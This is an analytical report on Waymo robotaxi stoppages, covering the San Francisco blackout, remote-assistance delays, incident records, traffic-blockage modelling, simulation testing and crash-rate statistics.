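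These calls came on a day when dispatchers received 3,978 emergency calls, compared with 2,785 on an average day. The great majority of those emergency calls had nothing to do with robotaxis, but a dispatcher waiting for Waymo to answer has less time for anyone else.

Waymo had an earlier warning on 8 June 2025, another day when the city activated its emergency operations centre. Dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

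### Weighing the explanations

The evidence best supports an explanation that combines an overcautious rule with too little capacity to answer the requests it produced. Waymo has in substance confirmed both, attributing the confirmation checks to "an abundance of caution" and acknowledging that a backlog of requests delayed its answers.

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance and argued that letting the vehicles proceed without the check could have resolved the jams. That would have removed the queue but perhaps made the vehicles less safe, since there is some reason for caution at a dark junction. The Taxi Workers Alliance cites online comments about Waymos that drove through dark junctions without stopping and had near misses with human drivers. Nobody has verified those comments, and they come second-hand from an opponent.

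A good rule would account for the length of the queue. A check that takes five seconds is worth making even if it rarely changes the decision. If the answer will take 20 minutes, the vehicle should pull over before the junction or cross with extra care, because waiting in the lane is itself dangerous. Waymo's vehicles apparently applied their rule the same way regardless of the wait.

It is harder to establish whether Waymo had too few staff. Koopman told Fortune that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, because the company could not help so many vehicles at once. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, called for backup remote staff in a catastrophic failure. Jain told the city's supervisors that Waymo can add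 agents as demand rises. If so, it did not add them quickly enough on 20 December. Waymo has since improved its arrangements for adding staff, which suggests that the old ones were inadequate.

Koopman also thought that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as vehicles started having problems. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, said the company did not cancel trips at once because its protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations. PG&E's early estimates of when power would return were also too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco. These points are only a partial defence, because PG&E said at 3:30 p.m. that it could not yet confirm the estimate on its outage map, and Waymo could have stopped accepting new rides while it completed the trips already under way.

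Smith suggested several further explanations soon after the blackout and labelled them as speculation. One was that Waymo's system triaged requests poorly, so a vehicle in the middle of a busy junction might have waited behind one beside an empty kerb. SFCTA reports that Waymo later introduced a kind of triage for operational problems. This hints that its earlier system was weak, but it does not show how much delay resulted.

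Network trouble probably played a smaller part. On 22 December, a Waymo spokesperson told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that the outage's "impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. Waymo's post the next day and its January filing mention only the surge in requests. A complete loss of contact is unlikely, since the requests got through and nearly all the stopped vehicles eventually drove on. Slow or intermittent connections on some streets would fit both accounts.

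No public evidence from that night supports Smith's guess that the vehicles rejected moves suggested by remote staff, and Waymo has not confirmed it. Logs of any suggestions the vehicles refused would show whether the guess is correct.

There is better evidence that the vehicles blocked one another. A resident of the Mission District told Fortune that he saw five Waymos crowding one junction. A photograph in the Taxi Workers Alliance's filing shows at least ten in a line on Broadway, near a stretch that has a stop sign instead of a signal, so the traffic ahead may have stopped them rather than a dark signal. Waymo accepts that its vehicles added to congestion and that some stopped behind other stationary vehicles, but it has not said how many blocked one another.

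A comparison with another fleet would help separate Waymo's own weaknesses from the general difficulty of driving in a blackout. The regulator asked whether other companies had similar stoppages, but Waymo did not answer that question in its filing. Zoox, which had begun operating in the city, did not respond when Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell asked about its service.

### What Waymo disclosed and withheld

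At a Public Utilities Commission conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative refused to disclose the number of stalled vehicles or the timeline of events, calling both trade secrets. Three weeks later, the company voluntarily released the number of stoppages but insisted it had not given up its claim to keep such data confidential.

The filing still omits the number of confirmation requests, the response times and the duration of the stops. The commission had asked how long the stops lasted and whether the stopped vehicles had passengers. Waymo described how a rider can leave a stopped vehicle but did not say how many riders were in the stopped vehicles.

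On 2 March 2026, a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, publicly questioned Waymo. Cooper apologised and accepted "full responsibility for the communication gaps that occurred that evening". According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic, how many remote staff it had per vehicle, or when it would have the capacity to respond faster. Cooper also could not say how many extra people Waymo had hired for surges.

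KQED reports that Waymo gave its usual figure of 70 remote staff, but apparently not the number on duty during the blackout, which is needed to judge whether the company was short-staffed. City officials need the location and duration of each stop to plan for the next emergency, and they have asked the commission to reject Waymo's confidentiality claims.

### The remedy and later tests

By the end of January, Waymo had set up an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, so that staff could react sooner. It had also built a way to tell vehicles that their whole region is blacked out, which makes them send fewer requests. Jain told the hearing that vehicles need not contact remote assistance about dark signals at all during a regionwide outage, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). Cooper added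 that Waymo had revised its procedures for power cuts, and SFCTA reports more training for hotline staff.

Marking the region is the most promising of these changes because it reduces the number of requests that vehicles send. Extra staff would help only until requests exceeded the number they could handle, and a fleet twice as large could send twice as many requests in the same blackout.

The remedy depends on Waymo mapping the outage quickly and correctly, and updating the boundary as power returns street by street. The vehicles also need a working connection to receive it. Police directed traffic at some junctions during the blackout, and a vehicle that crosses without sending a request must recognise the officer. This can fail, and in November 2026 Waymo issued a recall over vehicles that moved off when something hid an officer from view. Fewer requests could therefore mean fewer jams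 but more unsafe crossings, and Waymo's public accounts contain no test results for either.

It is unclear whether a later blackout of similar size has tested the changes. San Francisco has since had two other clusters of stopped Waymos, but with different triggers. In one, on 4 July 2026, dozens were stuck in traffic near the Presidio after a fireworks display, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Better handling of dark signals would not have freed them.

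The flood of 18 November 2026 was a partial test of Waymo's emergency management. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that the company tracked the storm, reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service at about 11 a.m. It mentions two stranded vehicles, one of which blocked a flooded junction at Oak and Cole Streets. Waymo appears to have acted earlier than it did in the blackout. But it had warning of the storm, which it would not have of a substation fire, so the flood is weak evidence of how the company would handle another sudden power cut.

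## How stopped vehicles recover, in incident records and videos

More than 96 per cent of Waymo's stoppages in the San Francisco blackout ended when the vehicle drove on, and people retrieved the rest. Most stops on ordinary days probably also end without anyone going to the vehicle, but outsiders can't calculate the share. City logs mostly contain the stops that somebody complained about, and the companies keep most details of the others confidential.

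### Who gets the vehicle moving

Sometimes a stopped vehicle can drive on once the obstacle is gone. *Waymos stalled, confused in San Francisco as people climb* (Wang, 2025) describes a late-night crowd in the Marina District surrounding an empty Waymo and several men climbing on it. At one point three Waymos were stationary. Police moved the crowd aside, and the vehicle drove away by itself. In a record of who drove the vehicle, this would count as a self-recovery, even though police had to clear the way.

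Remote assistance is involved in far more stops. Waymo's vehicles made about 1,760 remote assistance stops a day in California in the third quarter of 2026. San Francisco's emergency management department records only dozens of robotaxi incidents a month. That count comes from GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site, which summarises a Fast Company investigation of hundreds of pages of public documents from San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix. The state figure covers more cities and includes very short stops, so the two are not directly comparable. But the gap is so large that most remote assistance stops must be missing from city records.

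If advice fails, roadside staff may have to come. At about 9:30 p.m. on 16 April 2024, a Waymo returning to its San Francisco depot drove down a closed road towards a Highway 101 on-ramp and pulled over in a coned-off area. Five more Waymos and several human drivers followed it. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) reports that Waymo's roadside team cleared all the lanes within 30 minutes. The company also rerouted its other vehicles, which kept the queue from growing.

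The first vehicle couldn't reroute because the only other way out was the freeway, where Waymo still required a human driver. This was a limit on its operational design domain, so more training data would not have helped. A driver reported on Reddit that a few people had meanwhile got out and moved the cones and a sign to let traffic through. A city bus behind him couldn't take that detour.

Police officers and firefighters sometimes move the stopped vehicles themselves. The news site TechCrunch documented six such cases from public records, body camera footage and interviews, according to an AI-written summary in The Machine Herald (2026). The total may be higher, but Waymo has not disclosed it or how often its roadside staff arrived before the emergency services had to act. Waymo says it has trained more than 30,000 first responders to deal with its vehicles. GSMinfo reports that officers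 in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty Waymo so that it contacts support.

Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs San Francisco's emergency management department, objects to this use of public staff. Landymore quotes her as saying, "Our first responders should not be AAA roadside assistance." (AAA is the American motoring club.)

A high rate of self-recovery can hide long delays. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 95 of 100 stops end after half a minute and the other five last 30 minutes each, until roadside staff arrive. The operator could truthfully report that 95 per cent of stops needed no visit, but the other five would account for 150 of the 197.5 minutes that the vehicles spent stopped, or about three-quarters.

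### What each record counts and misses

San Francisco's Traffic Management Center first logged complaints about stalled robotaxis as "unplanned stops". Complaints rose after Waymo phased out the safety monitors in its cars in June 2024, and the city created a separate category, "Driverless Car Incidents". Fast Company obtained the data and found that the center's calls to Waymo had averaged about 20 minutes since 2024, with no sign of getting shorter, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows*.

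It is unclear what those 20 minutes measure. Wilkins describes them as call times, but in GSMinfo's summary of the later investigation, Missy Cummings of George Mason University says each delay took about 20 minutes on average to resolve. These times can differ, because a call can end before the vehicle moves and a vehicle may stand for some time before anyone phones. Emergency dispatchers' calls to Waymo during the blackout were much shorter on average, so a 20-minute call about an ordinary stop would be surprising. The figure may be the time between opening and closing a log entry, but confirming this would require the log.

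A typical stop does not last 20 minutes, because the log covers only the stops that people report. A vehicle that moves off after 15 seconds rarely prompts a complaint, while one that blocks a bus for half an hour probably does. If 980 stops last one minute and 20 last 20 minutes, the average is about 1.4 minutes, but a log that contains only the long stops would show an average of 20. The log is still useful for judging the burden on city staff, who have to deal with the reported stops.

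The later investigation covers more kinds of problems, so its totals can't be used to count stoppages. GSMinfo reports that San Francisco bus drivers had recorded more than 100 problems with Waymos, and the emergency department's entries include vehicles in cycle lanes and two collisions with dogs. Police in Austin described Waymos that failed to recognise funeral processions or entered areas police had closed. One nearly hit a lorry and then stopped in the middle of a junction.

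Transit records measure the effect on passengers more directly. Wired magazine obtained about six months of records from San Francisco's transit agency, which show that driverless test cars directly delayed its vehicles by at least 83 minutes in total. According to Slashdot's *Frozen Driverless Cars are Delaying San Francisco's Buses*, one Cruise car that stayed stopped at a green light held up a light-rail train for nearly 16 minutes, which would be almost a fifth of that total. The total excludes knock-on delays to other lines. It also dates from the early 2020s, when the fleets were much smaller, so it is a poor guide to the amount of delay today.

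California's regulator receives the most complete data. Operators must report where their vehicles stop away from the kerb and how long the stoppages last. But Waymo has marked both as confidential in its filings, as Hatlestad (2026) complains in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*. Hatlestad campaigns for public transport and against robotaxi expansion, but the complaint is consistent with Waymo's refusal to disclose how long its vehicles were stopped during the blackout.

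Even complete stoppage data would omit some harm. California counts only stops of at least two minutes, so the data would exclude a 90-second stop in front of an ambulance. A stoppage record also may not show who was stuck behind the vehicle, so researchers would have to match the stop's time and location with the records of fire engines, ambulances and buses. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, acknowledges that the city's own records "cannot provide a comprehensive view" of how robotaxis affected emergency response in the blackout.

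### Delays to emergency crews

Fire department reports cover fewer incidents but describe the consequences in more detail. In one, a Waymo stopped on narrow Julian Avenue in San Francisco's Mission District and blocked a fire department vehicle on its way to a medical emergency. The crew had to back up and drive around the block, which delayed them by four minutes, according to department records cited by The Frisc. The Waymo may have moved soon afterwards, so a log of how long it was stopped would not show how long the crew's detour took.

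In March 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped across the road in front of emergency crews responding to a mass shooting. An officer arrived shortly afterwards and moved it, according to Land Line's *Waymo driverless vehicle has close call with train*. AI Directory reports that Austin officials later told federal regulators about a driverless vehicle that held up an ambulance for about two minutes, apparently in the same incident. That delay is short compared with those in the San Francisco log, but the crew was heading to people with gunshot wounds.

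Some officials think the problem is getting worse. At the same private meeting with NHTSA, San Francisco officials complained of "backsliding" after earlier improvements, and the fire chief said Waymos now frequently blocked fire station exits. Lieutenant William White of the Austin police said the vehicles often failed to respond to officers' hand signals, contrary to what Waymo had told first responders, according to WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*. In July, NHTSA's head wrote that his agency had identified "a clear pattern" of autonomous vehicles interfering with emergency crews, The Star reports.

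These officials see the incidents firsthand, but none of their published statements gives a rate. Waymo's fleet had grown several-fold, so crews would meet stopped vehicles more often even if each one caused less trouble than before. Human drivers also block fire engines. The most useful comparison would be between the minutes crews lose to robotaxis and to human-driven cars per thousand emergency calls. Crews would have to record every obstruction during emergencies, when they have more urgent work.

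According to GSMinfo, White said that Waymos do not always cause problems, but that a problem with one is much harder to resolve than a problem with a human driver. An officer can shout at a driver to back up. If an empty vehicle misreads an officer's gesture, the officer has to contact the company or get into the vehicle, which takes time away from the emergency.

### What videos show

A video can show details that public logs omit, such as a vehicle's position and what was happening around it. On the evening of 16 November 2026, a bystander filmed a Waymo at a light-rail crossing beside a station in San Diego's Little Italy district. SicurAUTO's *Waymo impazzisce al passaggio a livello* describes the clip, which begins with the vehicle already between the lowered barriers, on a wet road with red lights flashing. After some hesitation, the vehicle reverses through the barrier behind it,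 then drives clear of the tracks as a train passes in the background.

Accounts differ on whether anyone was inside. SicurAUTO reports that the vehicle had no passengers. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu* cites a station guard, who told a local broadcaster that two passengers had got out when they saw the barriers coming down. Both reports can be true if SicurAUTO is describing the moment the vehicle reversed, since by the guard's account it was empty by then. The vehicle reversed off the tracks with no one at the wheel, breaking its rear window on the barrier, and a Waymo employee later had to drive it away.

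San Diego's transit agency is investigating, according to KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026). Waymo did not answer questions about the incident and said only that its service continued to operate safely on surface streets. The clip starts too late to show why the vehicle was stopped on the tracks. SicurAUTO may be right to blame the software for entering the crossing without being sure it could leave in time, but the car in front might have stopped unexpectedly, or the vehicle might have stayed put because its passengers were getting out. It is also unknown whether the software or a remote agent chose to reverse. The stop on the tracks is the failure that needs explaining, because breaking the barrier was probably the right choice once a train was due, and a witness on the recording thought so too.

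Company data can make an incident look less serious than it does on video. On 7 March 2026, someone in Austin filmed a train passing an empty Waymo that had stopped between the crossing's barrier and the tracks. Waymo said that the lights had only just begun to flash, and that braking hard enough to stop before the barrier would have risked a rear-end collision. The company said the vehicle was more than 2.5 metres from the tracks, according to BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing*. The vehicle was out of the train's path but apparently too close to the tracks, since Texas advises drivers to stop at least 15 feet (4.6 metres) from the nearest rail, according to Land Line.

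Waymo also said its vehicles had passed through more than 300 similar crossings without trouble, though it stopped using such routes while it did more testing. If those 300 passages were a fair sample, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

Passengers' recordings can start before the trouble, which makes them better evidence than most bystanders' clips. In 2021, passenger Joel Johnson was filming his Waymo ride in Arizona when the vehicle had trouble with traffic cones. Waymo later said its remote staff had given the vehicle incorrect guidance. Without that statement, a viewer could reasonably have blamed the driving software for everything after the first stop.

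In the autumn of 2026, another passenger recorded a ride in Atlanta on which a Waymo had trouble beside some hanging chains. A support agent said the car was not taking the suggestion it had been sent. This is rare public evidence that a vehicle may not follow remote advice on a real trip. The video doesn't show what the suggestion was, or whether the car was right not to follow it. The software may have mistaken a clear gap for a blocked one. Waymo had recalled its software in 2025 because vehicles sometimes hit chains and gates, and the fix might have made later versions too cautious around chains, but nothing public confirms this.

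Repeated stalls at one corner in Culver City, California, in March 2026 suggest a local cause, such as a map error or an awkward road layout, because a fault equally likely everywhere would rarely cause several stalls at the same corner. However, a neighbour who has seen one stall may watch for the next, so that corner can appear in more videos than other corners where vehicles stall as often. Waymo could check by comparing the share of its vehicles that stall there with the share at similar corners nearby.

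In June 2026, two Waymos reportedly sat at a traffic light for 50 minutes. Confirming that duration would require a continuous recording or two recordings with reliable timestamps. A bystander would struggle to tell whether the light was stuck on red, the vehicles had lost their connection, or one was waiting for the other to move.

### What videos leave out

People film failures but not uneventful trips, so the number of videos is a poor guide to how often vehicles fail. Suppose that one trip in 10,000 ends in a stall that somebody notices, and that people film a tenth of these stalls. A fleet making 500,000 trips a week would produce five new videos a week. If weekly trips then grew tenfold and the stall rate fell by 90%, there would still be five new videos a week.

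Most bystander videos start after the vehicle has stopped, so they miss the event that caused the stop. Many end before the vehicle moves again. The videos also can't show whether the software has misread the scene, sent a confirmation request or lost its connection.

Investigators could use the operator's logs to distinguish between these causes. They would need to know when the vehicle stopped, the reason the software recorded, what objects the vehicle had detected and the state of its connection. They would also need to know when the vehicle requested help, when an agent opened the request, what the agent answered and whether the vehicle accepted the answer. The logs should also show when the vehicle moved again and who was driving.

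With these times, investigators could divide a stop into parts. In a hypothetical 12-minute stop, a vehicle requests help after five seconds, waits ten minutes for an agent, gets an answer within 20 seconds and is blocked by traffic for the rest. More staff could shorten that stop by almost ten minutes, but better perception would shorten it only if the vehicle no longer needed to ask for help. If the agent had answered at once but the vehicle had rejected the answer for ten minutes, more staff would not have helped.

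### How a few stopped vehicles block a street

One stopped vehicle can block everyone behind it on a street with one lane in each direction and parked cars on both sides, but it takes several to block a wider road. Five disabled Cruise vehicles once blocked a street in San Francisco's Mission District, delaying a bus with 45 passengers for at least 13 minutes (Slashdot's *Blocked Traffic, Disrupted Firefighters*).

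Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, calculated how many connected cars hackers would have to disable at once to block a whole city. They simulated a three-lane road where the other cars tried to change lanes to get around the disabled ones. Traffic stopped completely in about 85 per cent of runs. The runs covered every case from no disabled cars to all of them, so that figure is not a forecast.

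A road is blocked when disabled cars in neighbouring lanes are too close together for another car to pass between them. Vivek and colleagues set the minimum distance, s, at 14 metres between the centres of the two cars, or twice the space that a car takes up in dense traffic. For a road of length L with two lanes and ρ disabled cars per kilometre in each lane, the probability of at least one blockage is

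P = 1 − [1 − (s/L)(2 − s/L)]^((Lρ)²)

The term (s/L)(2 − s/L) is the chance that two cars placed at random, one in each lane, are less than s apart. Each lane has Lρ disabled cars, so there are (Lρ)² such pairs. On a one-kilometre road with six disabled cars in each lane, each of the 36 pairs has a 2.8 per cent chance of blocking the road. The chance that at least one pair does is about 64 per cent, even though the 12 cars occupy very little of the road.

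Vivek and colleagues found that the formula closely fitted both their simulations and recorded positions of real traffic. They then used it to block streets at random on a map of Manhattan.

| Disabled cars per km in each lane | Effect on Manhattan's streets |
|---|---|
| Just above 0 | Single-lane streets become impassable |
| Up to about 10 | Small groups of streets are cut off, but nearly all hospitals and fire stations remain within reach |
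| About 13 | The network breaks into separate pieces |
| Above about 20 | Almost every street is blocked |

The threshold of 13 equals about 30 per cent of all vehicles in moderate traffic. No current robotaxi fleet comes near that share. More than 95 per cent of Manhattan's street links stayed open with up to about 2,500 disabled cars, and Waymo has only about 1,200 vehicles in the whole San Francisco area. San Francisco's streets differ from Manhattan's, but a robotaxi failure that splits a large city into disconnected areas looks very unlikely for now.

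Far fewer vehicles can block a local area. In one random run, 2,500 disabled cars blocked more than 70 per cent of the streets just south of Central Park but left most of the island open. Vivek and colleagues also simulated vehicles moving on a grid like Manhattan's, where queues slowed traffic at densities below the threshold.

Robotaxis don't stop at random places, which can make a small number of them much more disruptive. Suppose that 50 vehicles stop on two-lane roads, 25 in each lane. The formula gives a 16 per cent chance of at least one complete blockage if they are scattered over 100 kilometres of road, and a chance of over 99.9 per cent if they are all on the same two kilometres. A dead traffic signal or a fireworks display can concentrate stopped vehicles in this way.

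The model also leaves out junctions. Vivek and colleagues justified this by estimating that randomly placed cars would block only about one junction in Manhattan. But a robotaxi that is unsure about a traffic signal is likely to stop at the junction, where it can obstruct two streets at once. In this respect, the model underestimates the disruption from a robotaxi failure.

In other respects, the model overestimates the risk. Its disabled cars never move again, whereas most robotaxis recover within minutes, and some pull over before stopping. A queue of ten robotaxis in one lane leaves the next lane open, so clustered stops can sometimes disrupt traffic less than stops at random positions. The model also doesn't allow human drivers to pass on the wrong side of the road, as some may do. Its thresholds are best read as a guide to how quickly the risk rises with density. To predict a real jam,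 an operator would need a model of its own vehicles' stops.

### The fireworks jam of 4 July 2026

More than 100,000 people went to San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks on 4 July 2026. Waymo had sent an employee to the city's emergency operations centre and agreed to restrict where riders could hail its vehicles. The fire chief told The New York Times that a team was ready to take manual control of any vehicles that got stuck. A geofence, or digital boundary, was also meant to keep vehicles out of certain areas, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*.

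Reports of stalled Waymos nevertheless reached the operations centre before 7:30 p.m., two hours before the show. A long line of them blocked Edie Road, which leads to a roundabout in the Presidio, a large park beside the Golden Gate Bridge (SFist's *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (2026)). The area has few ways in or out, so drivers had little chance of avoiding a blocked road. Shuttle buses got stuck in the same traffic. Gazetteer SF reports that Dave Guingona, who was there for two hours, told NBC News that people got out of their cars and yelled at the Waymos.

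Waymo has not given a total for the vehicles, and news counts differ. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* gives around a dozen, while Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis disabled and towed during San Francisco's July 4 gridlock*, reports that more than a dozen appeared to be disabled. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports "dozens" stranded in traffic. The lower counts may cover only vehicles that had broken down or lost power, and the higher one may include those that were stuck but still working.

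Some vehicles ran out of charge as they waited and needed towing. Waymo confirmed that batteries had died, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed*, but did not disclose how many. An electric car's computers, sensors and air conditioning draw power even when it is stationary. With invented figures of two kilowatts of draw and six kilowatt-hours of charge left, a car would run out after three hours. This suggests that the vehicles that died had probably entered the area with little charge. Waymo could reduce this risk by sending vehicles with low batteries to charge before a major event.

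Once the batteries were flat, neither the software nor a remote agent could move the vehicles, and tow trucks couldn't get through the traffic. The city's emergency management department wrote that the stalled Waymos were not cleared for two hours. CBS News reports that some removals took three to four hours. The longer times may be for vehicles that stalled later in the evening, or may include the wait for a tow truck after the street reopened. On the ramp in 2024, Waymo's staff cleared six vehicles within 30 minutes because they could reach them.

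Waymo's contribution to the jam is harder to determine. Uber told the city's supervisors that 66 per cent of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 mph or less at 9 p.m., twice the share during an air show the previous October. Uber blamed obstructions by Waymo, but the two companies compete, and slow traffic alone does not show what caused it. Waymo pointed to unplanned road closures but accepted that its vehicles had added to the congestion. Rafael Mandelman, president of the Board of Supervisors, called Waymos only one part of a "stew of bad things", though he wanted state regulators to consider keeping them off the streets during major events.

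## How rare situations are simulated and tested, and what the crash record shows

A city has few evenings like San Francisco's on 4 July 2026, so a robotaxi company can't learn to handle them through practice alone. Developers also search past driving for related scenes, simulate others, and test new software on both. After the software is released, crash records partly show how well this worked.

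### From fleet logs to a new release

Suppose a robotaxi has driven between cones into a closed lane. In a step called mining, engineers search the fleet's logs for similar scenes, including ones that other vehicles handled well. People or software then label each scene with where the closure began and what the vehicle should have done. The engineers add the labelled scenes to the training data and retrain the network. They have to limit the share of closed-lane scenes, because a network trained on too many may start braking for every stray cone.

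Next, the engineers replay old recordings through the new software and compare the paths it proposes with the correct ones. Replay takes little compute and uses real sensor readings. But if the new software would have braked earlier than the old, the rest of the recording shows the road from the wrong position. Closed-loop simulation avoids this by generating new sensor readings after every move, and the simulated traffic can also react to the car.

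Waymo says it evaluates each candidate release against approval guidelines. It also maintains a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. After a release, vehicles running the new software produce logs that engineers use to repeat the process.

The weak point is the search for errors in driving logs. Engineers can easily find cases where a vehicle asked for help or braked hard, but if it misread a scene and drove on smoothly, they may find no sign of the error unless somebody complains.

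### Waymo's long-tail dataset

Waymo has published some of the rare scenes from its logs. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 clips from automated and manual driving, each 20 seconds long with images from eight cameras. Some cities appear only in the test clips, which helps to show how a model performs in a new city.

The Waymo team found the clips by combining written rules with searches by multimodal language models. The rules covered road closures, people in uniform directing traffic, animals, flooded roads and emergency vehicles blocking the way. They used labels that Waymo's software had already attached to the logs, such as the positions and predicted movements of other vehicles. For unusual objects, the team searched the database with Google's Gemini.

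In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of logs, this process selected 6,888 miles. Human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of those, or 0.03 per cent of the total, which is roughly one mile in 3,000. That is rare for one driver, but Waymo's vehicles, at 550,000 miles a day, would drive about 180 such miles daily. A situation that arises once in ten million miles would more likely than not be missing from the trial logs, so the dataset covers the more common part of the long tail.

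Labellers found the moment in each clip when the vehicle had to make a decision. Another model proposed up to 64 paths from that point, and the labellers chose three and scored them out of 10. They took off two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. At least one path in every clip had to count as safe and feasible.

A model being tested proposes its own five-second path. Its score depends on how close it comes to a path that the labellers marked highly:

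score = s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here s is the labellers' mark, and d is the larger of the sideways and lengthwise errors after each is divided by its tolerance. Above about 25 mph, the sideways tolerance is 1 metre after three seconds and 1.8 metres after five, and the lengthwise tolerance is four times as large. A path 1.5 metres to the side of a 10-point path after three seconds would earn 3.2 for that moment. The final score uses the best match among the three paths, averages the results at three and five seconds, and can't fall below 4.

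Labeller-based scoring has an advantage over measuring how far a model's path is from the human driver's, because braking and swerving may both be reasonable. The two measures often rank models differently. For example, the WayNet model had one of the lowest average distance errors on the public leaderboard but a lower labeller-based score than most other models.

Six models that Xu and colleagues discuss in detail scored between 7.54 and 7.99. The best, Poutine, builds on a vision-language model. Its developers used the test's own scoring method as a training reward, which probably gave it an advantage over a model rewarded for a small distance error.

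An average near 8 can include poor results on many clips, since a model that scored 10 on two-thirds of them and the minimum of 4 on the rest would average 8. Someone deciding whether to release the software would need to know which clips had the low scores. Extra training data also made little difference in a separate test of Waymo's simplest model, whose score rose from 7.14 to 7.22 after fine-tuning on the rare clips.

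The test is open loop, because realistic sensor simulation for every model would have cost too much.

### Generated scenes

In February, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that creates scenes its fleet has never encountered. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind network that generates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained the network further to produce matching camera images and lidar readings.

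Engineers can control the scene in three ways. They can change how the simulated vehicle drives, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can rearrange the road, signals and other road users. They can also describe a change, such as snow or nightfall, in words. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a lorry facing the wrong way and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

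About two months after the announcement that included the flood example, a Waymo in San Antonio detected floodwater but drove into it. Waymo has not disclosed whether it had tested the car's software on simulated floods. If it had, the fault may have been in the simulated scenes, the choice of road speeds, or what the engineers counted as a pass.

Waymo's announcement gives no measurements of realism. A video that convinces a person may still be a poor test, because the driving software may respond to details that people overlook. The simulated lidar needs particular care because Genie's broad knowledge came from ordinary video, which contains no laser readings of elephants or floodwater. Runwal and colleagues' warning about detectors also applies. If generated images differ consistently from real ones, software may learn to recognise the simulator instead of the hazard.

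A good check would be to rebuild real scenes that the world model never saw in training, run the same software on both versions, and compare where it brakes and which path it picks. The most demanding test would use known failures. For example, Waymo could recreate the 13 times its vehicles entered freeway work zones in spring 2026 and run the software they had at the time. If the simulated vehicles stopped safely at the cones, the simulation would be missing something that contributed to the real failures.

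No such comparison is possible for a tornado. Engineers could check parts of the scene separately, such as flying debris or very heavy rain, but they would have to assume the parts are still realistic when combined. An outside laboratory could test that assumption for less extreme scenes by staging the same hazards on a closed track and in simulation.

### Why miles alone prove little about rare events

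Minor collisions happen far more often than severe ones, so a fleet can measure their rate much sooner. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) made this point when Waymo had 6.1 million miles of automated driving with trained operators on board. That was enough to detect moderate or large differences in low-severity events, but detecting differences in severe events takes many more miles.

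Often the fleet has had no severe events at all. Suppose that an event happens at a constant rate of λ per mile, and that each mile is independent of the others. The chance of none in n miles is

P(no events) = e^(−λn)

To find the highest rate that is still plausible at the 95 per cent confidence level, set this chance to 0.05. Then λn = −ln 0.05, which is about 3, so

λ ≤ 3/n

The rule of three can be applied directly to Waymo's crash data. By the end of June 2026, the company had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and three of its five areas had no recorded crash with a serious injury or death.

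| Area | Miles | Upper limit per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.142 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.348 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, zero crashes is strong evidence that Waymo has a much lower rate than human drivers. In Atlanta, Waymo's true rate could still be higher than the human rate. Austin is borderline, because the rule of three gives a one-sided limit, and a two-sided 95 per cent interval would use 3.7 instead of 3, raising the limit to 0.175, just above the human rate. A zero may also change later, because Waymo marks a crash's severity as "unknown" until it has the police report.

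Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the best-known version of this argument in *Driving to Safety* (2016). US roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would therefore need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

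Waymo now drives that distance in less than a year and a half, so mileage is a smaller obstacle than it was in 2016. But the company says it still has too few miles to draw conclusions about fatal crashes in the areas where it operates. Its miles also span many software releases, whereas the rule assumes a constant crash rate. At 50 million miles a quarter, a release used for a month would collect about 17 million miles. Even if it had no serious crashes, the upper limit on its serious crash rate would be 0.18 per million miles, close to the human average of 0.21. An older release's good record doesn't establish that a newer one is safe, since an update can introduce a new fault, as happened in the school bus failures.

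In a 2024 paper on autonomous vehicles, Henry Liu and Shuo Feng call the wider problem the "curse of rarity". Nearly all driving is uneventful, so each extra mile adds little to training or testing.

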